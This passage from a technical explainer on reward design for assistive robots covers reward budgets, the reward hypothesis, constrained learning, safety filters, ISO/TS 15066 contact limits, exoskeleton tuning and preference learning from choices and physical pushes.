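Each component can then earn at most $\eta$ times its share of the total weight. With a budget of $\eta = 1$ and weights of 2, 1 and 1, speed can earn up to 0.5 per step and the other two up to 0.25 each. Doubling all three weights leaves these limits unchanged. So unlike the users that Qin and colleagues simulated, a person who feels strongly about everything can't make their preferences count for more against the task. They can only shift reward from one preference to another.

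According to the paper, the budget is 40% to 50% of the maximum attainable reward per step. Judging by the published maximums, this range seems to mix two ways of calculating the share.

| Task | Maximum for the task | Maximum with preferences | Preferences as a share of the combined maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Bed bathing | 1,156 | 2,312 | 50% |
| Lifting an arm | 11,280 | 15,792 | 29% |
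| Feeding | 4,700 | 6,580 | 29% |
| Tooth brushing | 3,140 | 4,396 | 29% |

In the last three tasks, the preference reward is 40% of the maximum task reward. For preferences to make up half of the total reward, a designer has to set the preference budget equal to the task reward, not half of it.

The components also reward good behaviour, whereas the original simulator only penalised bad behaviour. By default, the person prefers a gripper speed between 0.06 and 0.14 m/s and a contact force between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons. Values inside these ranges earn the full score. Outside them, the score follows a bell curve centred on the middle of the range, so the formula as printed drops abruptly from 1 to about 0.6 at the edge. A robot that stands still earns only about 4% of the points for speed, but in *Assistive Gym* it incurs no speed penalty.

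The penalty for poking, by contrast, is small. Each new contact has a weight of −0.03. If the three positive weights add up to 1, one extra poke subtracts 3% of the most reward the robot can get from preferences in a single step. A robot could make that up almost immediately by moving at the preferred speed.

Reserving a share of the score for preferences doesn't guarantee that they influence the robot's behaviour. If every available handover gets the same score for calm, as happened with participant 12's steady attention to the mug, the choice of plan depends only on the other criteria, however large the share for calm. A designer can check for this by scoring a few dozen different handovers and comparing how much each weighted term varies.

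### Is one number enough?

A designer who uses any of these rewards assumes that a single number can represent everything the person wants. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed a general version of this idea, the *reward hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward.

In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made a stronger claim, that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its abilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, first establishes that they meant a single number. They had written that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They preferred the scalar approach because they considered it more general, and regarded methods that keep several objectives separate as solutions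 to special cases. The reply disputes that preference.

No weighted combination of speed, posture and calm will choose plan B, so a reward built that way can't represent the preferences of a worker who wants B. A single score can still represent them if it is calculated differently, for instance as the lowest of the three scores.

I think the critics' practical argument is stronger. Once a robot has trained on a total score, making posture count for more usually means training it again. A designer who kept the scores separate can compare the plans under new weights. A robot can choose an action using a single number, but people also need to understand the choice and be able to change it.

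### When a suitable number exists

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis. They describe a goal as a ranking of possible *histories*, the sequences of what the agent observes and does, and of gambles between histories. The first four conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice, and a worker's ranking could violate any of them.

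*Completeness* requires the worker to judge how every pair of options compares, though they may be indifferent between two handovers. Someone who can't weigh a resident's dignity against a lower risk of choking doesn't meet this condition.

*Transitivity* rules out preferences that form a cycle. One person's preferences rarely do, but a group's can. If the employer ranks three plans A, B, C, the worker ranks them B, C, A, and the company doctor ranks them C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no single score can reproduce the majority's preferences.

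*Independence* means that mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which one is better. So a worker who likes handovers A and C equally must like a coin toss between them just as much. Some people wouldn't, because they dislike not knowing which handover is coming. The designer can account for this by including the worker's uncertainty in the description of what happened, but then the robot has to measure that uncertainty.

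*Continuity* means that if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A worker violates it by refusing to accept any chance of a crushed hand, however small, in exchange for a quicker handover. People take tiny risks of this kind whenever they switch on a drill, but many would still want the robot never to trade any risk of a crushed hand for speed.

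If a goal meets these four conditions, a scalar reward exists almost automatically. The reward for each step is the amount that step adds to the value of everything so far. But calculating it may require a complete memory of the past, which real robots don't have. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, which guarantees a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest observation and action.

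The fifth condition concerns how an event changes the importance of what comes after it. If a history begins with an event $t$, the difference in value between two continuations has to be $\gamma(t)$ times what it would have been without $t$, where $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. The event may make the rest matter less, or leave its importance unchanged, but it can't make the rest matter more. Together, the five conditions hold exactly when the value of a history $h$ that follows $t$ obeys

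$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Physical assistance can easily break this rule. Suppose a worker strains a shoulder while reaching for the tool, and afterwards cares twice as much whether the next handover is gentle. Representing this change would require $\gamma(t)=2$, which the rule doesn't allow. Letting the robot observe the soreness, for example by asking about it, fixes the problem because a rough handover to a worker with a sore shoulder then counts as a different event from one to a worker without.

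*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also reports tasks that no Markov reward can express. Suppose, for example, that the robot hands over a screwdriver and then a drill, and the worker wants both from the same side but doesn't care which. After a screwdriver from the left, the drill has to score higher from the left, and after a screwdriver from the right, it has to score higher from the right. No reward can meet both requirements if it scores each handover separately. The contradiction disappears if the robot remembers where it offered the screwdriver and the reward can use that memory.

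### When a designer can write it down

Together, the five conditions guarantee only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can construct the reward, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* presents algorithms that decide whether a task has one and build it if it does. However, these algorithms require a full statement of what the person wants, which the designer of an assistive robot doesn't have at the start. Most of the designer's work is getting that statement.

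Yuan and colleagues' exoskeleton policy has 18 inputs. Even if each could only be high or low, there would be 262,144 combinations. The walkers who tuned their own exoskeletons went through about 30 settings in 11 minutes. At that pace, one question about each combination would take about 1,600 hours of walking, not counting questions about the robot's actions.

In the basic version of the result, a history contains only what the agent observes and does, so the goal can't include back pain that no sensor registers. Bowling and colleagues extend the result to goals that a designer holds for a separate agent, where the reward can depend on what the designer experiences. For the tool handover, somebody who knows about the pain therefore has to keep supplying the score.

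In practice, designers avoid the 262,144 questions by assuming a simple form for the reward and asking the worker only for the numbers required to complete it. If the reward is a weighted sum of speed, posture and calm, and the ranges are fixed, the worker has to supply only two weights, because the third follows from them. But choosing a weighted sum rules out plan B before the worker has answered any questions.

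## Fixing limits and keeping the trade-offs visible

Plan B never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights, even though it is the only handover that is tolerable on speed, posture and calm. To make the robot choose it, a designer needs a rule that does more than add up the weighted scores.

### Three other ways to rank the plans

The simplest method is to set *limits first*. Suppose the designer requires at least 0.5 on posture and at least 0.4 on calm, then takes the fastest plan that meets both limits. A fails both, while B and C pass, so the robot uses B because it is faster. A worker can understand this rule and argue with it. The drawback is that a small change around a limit can abruptly change which plan the robot uses. If the designer raises the calm limit from 0.4 to 0.5, the robot switches to C and every handover takes 3.5 seconds longer. The rule also ignores any comfort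 above the limits, so a plan with a calm score of 0.41 would beat B if it saved a tenth of a second. Sometimes no plan will pass, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the robot does then, such as putting the tool down on the bench.

Under a *strict order of priorities*, the robot compares plans on the most important criterion and looks at the next one only to break a tie. It chooses A if speed comes first and C if posture or calm does. It never chooses B, which isn't the best on any criterion. Exact ties between measured scores are rare, so the first criterion decides nearly every choice. If that criterion is posture, the robot would make the worker wait much longer for a trivial improvement in posture.

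Designers can loosen the order by treating plans as tied if their scores are close to the best. If posture comes first and any score within 0.4 of the best counts as a tie, B ties with C and then wins on speed. But the result then depends on which plans are available. If a shelf blocks C, the gentle handover, the best remaining posture score is B's 0.55. A is within 0.4 of that, so the robot switches from B to A, which is more frightening for the worker.

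The third rule scores each plan by its *worst criterion*. A and C both get 0.2 and B gets 0.45, so B wins. This protects the worker from a plan that is terrible in one respect, but ignores almost everything else. A plan that scored 0.46 on all three criteria would beat B, although it would be slower and harder on the shoulder. The rule also depends on the ranges as much as a sum does. When the jammed gripper stretches the range for time to 33 seconds, C's lowest score rises to 0.73 and C wins easily.

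Limits seem the best choice for anything that could injure the worker or that the worker has ruled out. The worst-criterion rule suits the remaining criteria if a score of 0.4 on one scale is about as bad as a 0.4 on another.

### A limit on the average

So far each plan has had fixed scores. A learning robot produces thousands of slightly different handovers, and *constrained reinforcement learning* is the standard way to give it a limit during training. The optimiser looks for the policy with the most reward among those whose expected cost stays under a bound:

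$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, for example 1 whenever the robot presses too hard, $\gamma_c$ is the discount for costs, and $d$ is the allowance. The usual method turns the constraint back into a penalty. It maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the cost exceeds $d$, raising $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $d$ and lowering $\lambda$ when it is below. The designer therefore sets the allowance, and training finds the weight $\lambda$.

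The bound applies to an average, so it can permit an occasional hard squeeze. A robot that presses with 5 newtons in 99 handovers and 150 newtons in the hundredth averages 6.45 newtons, which satisfies a 10-newton limit. Limiting the average number of breaches works better than limiting the average force, but an allowance of 0.01 breaches per handover still permits one hard squeeze in a hundred. An allowance of zero doesn't solve the problem either, because training estimates the average from a limited sample of handovers and can miss rare breaches.

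Something like this happened in *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025), where a simulated robot picked small objects off a person's palm and was supposed to keep the force under 50 newtons. They compared their own method with two kinds of constrained reinforcement learning. One of these, constrained policy optimisation, had the lowest mean force of the three, at 6.1 newtons, but broke the limit most often, in 2.41% of episodes compared with 0.20% for each of the others. The standard deviation of its force was 44 newtons, which suggests a few very hard contacts among many light ones. It completed only a third of its attempts, so some of the low forces may come from attempts where the gripper never reached the hand. The published violation counts (seven for this method and one for each of the others, in 1,000 episodes) don't match these rates, but they give the same ranking.

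Constrained learning is better suited to limits that the robot may occasionally break. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that constrained learning clearly reduced how often a robot pressed a wrong button in a simulated navigation task. A similar limit for a feeding robot would allow two interruptions per meal.

### A filter that overrides the robot

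For limits that the robot must never break, a designer can add a *safety filter*, a separate program that checks every action before the robot carries it out. The version that Thumm and colleagues used, which they call a shield, works like this:

1. The policy proposes a movement.
2. The filter plans one small step of that movement, followed by an emergency manoeuvre that brings the robot to a full stop.
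3. It calculates all the space that the robot could occupy on the way, and all the space that the person could reach in the same time.
4. If the two never overlap, the robot takes the step.
5. If they do, the robot follows the last emergency manoeuvre that passed the check.

Because the robot always has a checked way to stop, the guarantee applies at every moment, not just on average. It holds only if the sensors locate the person correctly and the person moves no faster than the filter assumes.

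A policy that trains behind such a filter can come to rely on it. Thumm and colleagues trained a simulated six-joint arm to reach a target near a moving person. The trained policy did the task well but still triggered the emergency manoeuvre in 2.5% of its steps, or about ten times in a full 400-step episode. The task reward discouraged these stops only through the time lost. People may find the sudden braking uncomfortable, and the robot needs time to recover from it.

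One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the filter intervenes. In the navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot avoided the filter above all else and its reward collapsed. Thumm and colleagues had more success checking the whole proposed movement in advance. If it was likely to trigger a stop, they replaced it with a random safe movement or shifted it to a safe point nearby. Either method cut interventions near the person to about 0.25% of steps, with little or no loss of performance.

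These experiments always kept the filter on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) also tested a simulated drone without it. The drone had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt, and the best possible score was 250.

| How the drone trained | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
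| With the filter, small penalty for corrections | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With the filter, penalty 100 times larger | 210.7 | 210.7 |

The policy in the middle row depended heavily on the filter. It flew better than the unfiltered policy while the filter corrected it, but could hardly fly alone. A larger penalty removed this dependence on average, but all the policies still broke the limits once the researchers removed the filter. Adding a filter late can also reduce performance. In the first row, a policy trained without a filter lost about a tenth of its score when the researchers added one.

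The form of the penalty is one likely reason a penalty worked here but failed for Thumm and colleagues. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalised the squared size of the correction, so a slightly unsafe action lost little reward and the policy could improve gradually. A fixed penalty is the same however unsafe the action is. The tasks also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

Newer work favours training with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that filtering need not lower the best performance a policy can eventually reach within the safety limits. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns to avoid needless overrides.

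For a robot that works near people, the best performance is still whatever earns the most reward. If the reward leaves out abrupt stops, a robot that brakes hard in front of someone's face several times a minute could be optimal and formally safe. The designer should therefore count these interventions and include in the reward how they feel to the person.

A filter that prevents all contact also prevents handovers. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023), a set of simulated tasks for robots working with people, therefore uses a second mode for handovers, which slows the robot to 5 millimetres per second before any possible contact. If the filter held the arm to that speed over the last 5 centimetres, the worker would wait 10 seconds, longer than the whole of plan B takes.

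### What the standards allow

The best-known limits on how hard a robot may press on a person come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots that share a workspace with workers. It sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body. Here are some of the values for a body part that the robot has clamped in place.

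| Body part | Maximum force | Maximum pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest, at the breastbone | 140 N | 120 N/cm² |
| Upper arm, at the shoulder muscle | 150 N | 190 N/cm² |
| Hand, at the palm | 140 N | 260 N/cm² |

For a brief knock that the person can move away from, the specification doubles its limit for most of the body, but not for the face or skull.

According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and the force limits for broad contact. In the table, the two limits for the palm coincide at a contact area of about half a square centimetre, so a smaller contact reaches the pressure limit first. A screwdriver tip of a tenth of a square centimetre would reach it at 26 newtons, far below the 140 newtons allowed for the hand as a whole.

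Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporates the requirements of TS 15066, which was formerly separate. The contact limits are now in the second part of ISO 10218, which covers complete robot installations. However, ISO (2025) describes TS 15066 as a complement to the new edition, and the American standards body ANSI still includes the 2016 version of TS 15066 in the package it sells, *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*. In Europe, the regional standards body CEN (2025) has given countries until March 2027 to withdraw national standards that conflict with the second part. Until then, a reviewer may encounter both old and new documents and should ask which edition a limit came from.

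Many assistive robots fall outside this standard. The second part of ISO 10218 excludes places open to the public or to adults who are not at work, which seems to rule out a care home's dining room. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, fits better there. Its current edition dates from 2014, and in June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed the replacement as a final draft awaiting approval. That draft doesn't cover medical robots, so a stroke-therapy robot may need to meet medical-device standards instead.

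A robot can meet all the limits in the table and still be unpleasant to work with. For example, it could press a broad, padded surface against the worker's hand with 100 newtons at every handover. The limits are based largely on tests of when healthy adults begin to feel pain, which are a poor guide to what a care-home resident's fragile skin can tolerate. They also don't cover a robot that frightens someone without touching them.

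Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat stress, workload, trust and perceived safety as a safety concern separate from collisions. They reviewed 20 publications on robots that learn from people's feedback, and only one had measured perceived safety. A contact limit is therefore a minimum safety requirement, and the reward still has to favour gentler behaviour well below that limit.

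### Gentle contact in the reward

ContactRL puts that idea into practice by including force in the reward and adding a filter afterwards. The robot gets 500 points for reaching the object, plus a safety score whenever it touches the hand. Mulkana and colleagues give one formula for forces below 50 newtons and another for forces above, but both simplify to

$$r_{\text{safety}}=50-F$$

where $F$ is the force in newtons. As printed, then, nothing special happens at 50 newtons. Going from 49 to 51 lowers the reward by the same amount as going from 9 to 11.

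The final version doubles the safety score, so the two terms sum to $500+2(50-F)$, which is positive for forces below 300 newtons. The reward therefore encourages gentleness but doesn't limit force. Ignoring the smaller terms, the robot scores higher if it hits the hand with 250 newtons than if it never reaches the hand.

In simulation, the safety score made the robot gentler. A robot trained only to reach the object exceeded 50 newtons of force in 52% of attempts, and adding the safety score reduced this to 13%. Adding two more terms, meant to smooth the motion and shorten the steps near the hand, reduced it to 0.2%, and the robot succeeded in about 87% of attempts. Doubling the weight on safety without these terms made the robot overly cautious.

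Because random variation could still cause a hard contact, Mulkana and colleagues added a filter that caps the gripper's energy of motion:

$$\tfrac12 mv^2\le 0.30\ \text{J}$$

For a moving mass of 0.93 kg, this sets a speed limit of about 0.8 metres per second. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter slows the gripper without changing its direction.

They describe this as guaranteeing that the force stays under 50 newtons, but that depends on how far the hand gives way. Stopping 0.30 joules over 6 millimetres takes an average force of 50 newtons, and over 3 millimetres it takes 100. A cap on energy also offers little protection against clamping, because a robot pushing slowly on a trapped hand has almost no kinetic energy, however hard it presses. A separate limit on measured force would cover that case.

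In the real-world test, twelve healthy volunteers held out five small objects in two positions, three times each, for 360 handovers. The force on the palm never reached 10 newtons and stayed under 7 in 95% of the handovers. The robot pressed hardest when picking up a cylinder or a screw. Mulkana and colleagues had told the participants to be careful, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot. This may have mattered, because in a separate test only half of the robot's reaches ended within a centimetre of the target. All 360 handovers used the filter, so we can't tell from them how gentle the policy would be alone. The researchers didn't ask the participants whether the contact was comfortable, and they leave that question to future work.

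Dressing is harder to limit in this way because the sleeve presses on the arm throughout and its folds hide the points of contact. When Hao and colleagues simulated moving arms, predicting the force in advance, as in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, barely changed how far the sleeve got along the arm. Their own cut-off at 18 newtons uses measured force, so it doesn't depend on a prediction, but it reacts only after the force has built up.

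### Mapping one person's trade-offs

Limits rule out some plans but usually leave several. A designer can find all the Pareto-optimal settings and postpone choosing among them. Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026) did this for metabolic energy use and comfort in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, using a method they call MO-HILBO. They point out that fixed weights, like those in the study of walking speed and energy use in older adults, require researchers to know the wearer's priorities before the fitting starts.

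Their exoskeleton estimates the turning effort at the wearer's hip and supplies a share of it. The method adjusts three settings: the share when the hip flexes, the share when it extends (each from 0 to 30%), and a delay of up to 0.375 seconds. For each goal, a separate statistical model uses the settings the wearer has tried to predict the results of similar, untried ones, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

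The first three trials use random settings. After that, the method draws a new pair of random weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adding up to 1, before each trial. It scores the predicted results $u_1$ and $u_2$, both rescaled from 0 to 1, mainly by the worse one:

$$s=\min(w_1u_1,\;w_2u_2)+0.05\,(w_1u_1+w_2u_2)$$

The wearer then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. The small second term breaks ties on the first. Scoring by the worse result lets the method find compromises like plan B that a plain sum would miss. Changing the weights moves the search across the full range of trade-offs.

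The weights in this formula work backwards. Suppose one setting scores 0.8 for efficiency and 0.4 for comfort, and another scores 0.4 for efficiency and 0.8 for comfort. With a weight of 0.7 on comfort and 0.3 on efficiency, the more efficient setting scores higher overall, 0.27 to 0.15, because a larger weight makes comfort less likely to be the lower term. This does no harm while the weights are random, but anyone who reused the formula with a wearer's fixed priorities would give them the opposite of what they asked for.

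The three participants had an average age of about 25, and one had used the device before. Each walked on a treadmill for 24 three-minute trials while a mask measured their breathing. Once a minute, a tablet asked them to rate their comfort from 1 to 5, partly because people in pilot tests had often changed their minds during a trial. Having separate models for comfort and energy use makes this easy, since the comfort model can learn from three ratings per trial while the energy model learns from a single estimate.

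Janwani and colleagues then tested the predictions. For each person, they took three settings from the predicted Pareto-optimal set, one at each end and one in between, and three from the set the models predicted to be worst. Participants walked with each of the six settings for five minutes, in random order. The predicted optimal settings did clearly better than the predicted worst ones for all three people, but this is a weak test. A comparison with the manufacturer's usual setting would have been more informative.

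The stricter test was whether the models ranked the three good settings correctly. With three pairs of settings, two goals and three people, there were 18 orderings to predict. The models got 17 right and made their one mistake on metabolic cost. The two ends of a trade-off curve are the easiest points to tell apart. The 18 orderings also aren't independent, since along the curve the setting that is better for energy should be worse for comfort, but guessing would still rarely get 17 right.

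The participant who produced that mistake also had the starkest trade-off. This person was most comfortable with the exoskeleton switched off and most efficient with the flexion setting close to its maximum. Tuning for metabolic cost alone, as many exoskeleton studies do, would have given this person strong assistance, and they might well have preferred to take the device off. Of the three settings, only flexion moved this person between comfort and efficiency, because good results always needed a short delay and little help with extension.

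The other newcomer also preferred weak assistance for comfort. The experienced participant found strong assistance both comfortable and efficient. All three did badly with a long delay.

The results from three people show that the method can work within one session and that comfort and efficiency can conflict strongly for a real wearer, but not how common that conflict is. The difference between the experienced participant and the newcomers fits the earlier finding by Ingraham and colleagues that people who knew the technology wanted a stronger push, but with only one experienced person, it could just as easily come from body shape or taste. Nobody repeated the procedure on another day, so it is unclear how stable the curves are. Each session involved 102 minutes of walking, which many people who need an exoskeleton couldn't manage.

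### Who picks the point

MO-HILBO produces a trade-off curve, and someone still has to choose a point on it. Janwani and colleagues leave that choice to later work, but they mention that with only one range of settings left, adjusting them while walking would be much easier.

When both goals concern the wearer, as comfort and efficiency do, the wearer should choose the balance between them. The wearer feels the discomfort and spends the energy, and may want a different balance on a stroll than when rushing to a meeting. The device could offer a slider with comfort at one end and efficiency at the other. For a rehabilitation device, a clinician might first remove the part of the range where the motors do too much of the work.

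Choosing a trade-off is less simple when the goals belong to different people. At the workbench, a slider in the manager's office would let the manager speed up the work by putting more strain on the worker's shoulder. Fixed limits prevent the worst of these trades. Limits of 0.5 for posture and 0.4 for calm rule out plan A. The worker can then choose between B, which takes 7.5 seconds, and C, which takes 11, and can switch later in the shift when their arm is tired.

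## Learning a person's priorities from choices, ratings and pushes

A slider between comfort and efficiency works when only one trade-off is left to settle. If speed, posture and calm each have a separate weight, few workers would know how to set them, but most could try two handovers and say which they liked better. *Preference learning* estimates a reward from a person's choices or ratings. A robot can also learn from *physical corrections*, in which the person pushes or pulls it while it works.

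### From a choice to a weight

Learning from choices repeats four steps:

1. The robot shows the person two behaviours.
2. The person picks one.
3. A program adjusts the reward so that the choices recorded so far become likely under it.
4. The program selects the next pair.

The third step needs an assumption about how scores lead to choices. People don't always pick the option they would score higher, so the usual assumption gives a probability. For handovers A and C with scores $R_A$ and $R_C$, the *logistic choice formula* is

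$$P(\text{C over A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_C-R_A)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the higher score. At $\beta=0$ every choice is a coin toss, and at very large values the higher score always wins.

Take the fast plan A, which scored 1.0 for speed, 0.4 for posture and 0.2 for calm, and the gentle plan C, which scored 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Suppose the robot starts with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so A totals 0.72 and C totals 0.46. With $\beta=5$, the formula gives the worker a 21% chance of choosing C. The worker chooses C anyway. A simple update moves each weight towards the criteria on which C is better:

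$$w' = w+0.2\,(1-P)\,(s_C-s_A)$$

Here $1-P$ is 0.79 and the differences in score are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The weights become 0.47, 0.28 and 0.29, or 0.45, 0.27 and 0.28 after rescaling to add up to 1. The predicted chance that the worker chooses C rises to 42%. If the worker makes the same choice again, the chance rises to about 60%, and C becomes the robot's preferred plan.

The factor $1-P$ makes the weights change more after a surprising choice. If the robot had already predicted C with 95% confidence, the same choice would have changed the weights only about a sixteenth as much. But the robot can't distinguish how much someone cares from how consistently they answer using these choices, because doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ gives the same probabilities.

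Preference learning also can't fix a reward that has the wrong form. Suppose the worker likes the middling plan B and picks it over both A and C. Since no weights give B the highest total, the formula always gives at least one of these choices less than a 50% chance. However often the worker repeats them, the program has to treat some of these choices as mistakes. A designer who sees the same "mistake" repeatedly should check whether a weighted sum suits the worker's preferences before concluding that the worker is choosing wrongly.

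People get tired of answering, so it is best to ask about pairs that differ clearly in ways the program can't yet rank. If one handover is obviously better, the answer adds almost no information. When two handovers are nearly identical, the outcome is uncertain, but $s_C-s_A$ is close to zero, so the weights barely change.

### Twenty trials in an exoskeleton

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) reported an early test on people. Its algorithm, COSPAR, tuned the step length of Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints that enables people with impaired legs to walk. COSPAR estimates a separate utility for each step length instead of assuming a weighted sum, so it could represent a preference for a middle option like plan B. It assumes that similar lengths feel similar. It uses a bell-curve version of the choice formula,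 which behaves much like the logistic one.

Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials, with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. Before each trial, the algorithm randomly drew one of the utility curves that fitted the answers so far and tried the step length at its peak. It therefore still occasionally tried step lengths with little data. The participants compared each trial only with the one before, because they had trouble remembering more than two. They could also ask for a longer or shorter step, and the algorithm recorded the suggested length as preferred to the one they had just tried. In simulations, these suggestions improved learning in every setup that Tucker and colleagues tested.

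Afterwards, each participant walked with the step lengths that had the highest, an average and the lowest estimated utility, and ranked them without being told which was which. All three participants' rankings matched the estimates, which would happen by guessing only about once in 216 attempts. One participant repeated the procedure with two settings at a time, and the rankings matched again. This is good evidence that COSPAR learned broadly what each person preferred, but it doesn't show that the top step length was better than slightly shorter or longer ones.

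Tucker and colleagues also measured energy use and found no relation between it and preference, since Atalante can walk without effort from the wearer. Tuning this device to minimise energy use would therefore have meant optimising for noise in the measurements.

More recent work combines comparisons with *Bayesian optimisation*, which chooses each trial using both the predicted result and its uncertainty. Liu and colleagues used this method to tune six settings of a hip exoskeleton, the timing and strength of three points on the curve of assistance over a stride. Each round compared two combinations of these settings, one chosen with a larger bonus for uncertainty than the other. When a wearer had no preference, the program recorded one vote for each combination, which pulls the two estimates together.

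Five healthy people who already knew the device walked at three speeds. After 20 comparisons, they chose the optimised setting over a random one 90.7% of the time, which is consistent with 136 out of 150 choices. A session took about 21 minutes, or less than a minute per comparison.

Beating a random setting is a fairly easy test. Participants were less likely to pick the optimised setting when the random one resembled it, so the result doesn't show that 20 comparisons find the best setting. The settings also changed little towards the end of a session, but some of that stability may just reflect a narrow search, since the program drew 90% of its candidates from around the settings it already rated highly.

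The energy savings of 14.5% to 15.4% from the same project are relative to wearing the exoskeleton switched off. Compared with wearing no exoskeleton, the savings were 8.6% to 13.0% on a treadmill and 4.5% on an 800-metre outdoor walk. Only two or three people took part in these tests.

### Ratings and unprompted feedback

Ratings give the program more data than choices because a person can give several in one trial, while comparing two trials gives at most one answer. However, a wearer's 4 out of 5 in the first trial may not mean the same as a 4 in the last. Tucker and colleagues chose comparisons because earlier studies in fields such as web search and autonomous driving had found them more reliable than ratings.

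In a virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, feedback that users volunteered tracked their perceived safety better than feedback the system asked for. Timing may explain this, since people tend to speak up when something bothers them, while a prompt arrives whenever the program needs data. The robot was virtual, so the result may not apply to a physical robot that could hurt someone.

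A robot that relies on volunteered feedback has to interpret silence. A worker who doesn't complain may be comfortable, may have both hands full, or may be putting up with the robot to get the job done. I'd treat silence as weak evidence of comfort at most, and still have the robot occasionally ask the worker to compare options.

### When the person pushes the arm

Pushing the robot is the quickest way to object to what it is doing. Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance, giving way for safety and then returning to the planned path when the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats a push as information about the reward. The person has rejected the planned path and shown a better one, so a push works much like a choice between two paths.

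The robot first works out what path the person seems to want, by bending the rest of its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then compares the two paths on each criterion and changes the weights:

$$w'=w+\alpha\,\big[\Phi(\text{pushed path})-\Phi(\text{planned path})\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the total score for each criterion along the path and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot learns.

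Suppose the handover arm carries the 3 kg tool too high above the bench, and its reward has a weight of 0.3 for staying low and 0.5 for keeping the tool level. The worker pushes the arm down, which raises the total for staying low from 4 to 6. The push also tilts the tool slightly, so the total for keeping it level falls from 9 to 8.5. With $\alpha=0.05$, the new weights are 0.4 and 0.475. The robot then replans and finishes the movement closer to the bench.

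The correction carries over because the robot changes its weights and not just its path. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table then also moves closer to a second. In their first user study, participants could push a seven-jointed arm to teach it to do its task correctly, and they preferred the robot that learned from pushes.

But the worker never meant to make a level tool less important. An arm with many joints is hard to push in exactly one way, so Losey and colleagues also propose a version that changes only one weight per push, the one for the criterion that the push changed most (here, staying low). A worker who wants to change two things can correct them one after the other.

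Unlike the update for choices, this rule has no factor for surprise, so each push has its full effect even if the weights are already nearly right. Learning normally stops because the person has no reason to keep pushing once the arm does what they want.

### A push about something missing from the list

The method fails when the person cares about something that the reward leaves out. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot's reward includes distance from the table but not distance from people. Her push also happens to change the arm's height, so the robot gives more weight to staying near the table. It then moves lower but stays just as close to her.

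She then has two things to correct. Pushing the arm away again may make the same weight worse, and lifting it back up undoes the change without getting her what she wanted. In a simpler example in their later journal paper, someone tries to keep a mug upright, but the robot's reward accounts only for distance from the table. The weight never settles, and the robot's motion oscillates.

Changing one weight at a time doesn't help when the list of criteria omits distance from the body, because the rule picks whichever listed criterion changed most. Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't help either, because the program still assigns probabilities only to weights for the listed criteria.

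The remedy that Bobu and colleagues propose is to check whether the push was an efficient way to change any criterion the robot knows about. Someone who only wanted the arm lower would have pushed it straight down. The check goes like this:

1. Measure the push $u$ and how it changes each known criterion.
2. Calculate the smallest push $u^*$ that would have caused the same change.
3. Compare the effort of the two:

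$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of independent directions in which the push can act, and $\hat\beta$ has a similar role to $\beta$ in the choice formula. A high $\hat\beta$ means the known criteria explain the push well.

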